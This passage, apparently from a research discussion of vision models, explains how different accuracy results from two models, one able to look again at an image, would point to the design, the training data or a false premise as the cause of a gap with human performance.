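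If only the model that can look again reached human accuracy, including on the skill it was not trained on, the current design would be the likely cause of the gap. If both models levelled off at the same accuracy, the training examples or objective would be the more likely cause. If both kept improving and could judge rotated objects without being trained to, the fourth premise would be false.
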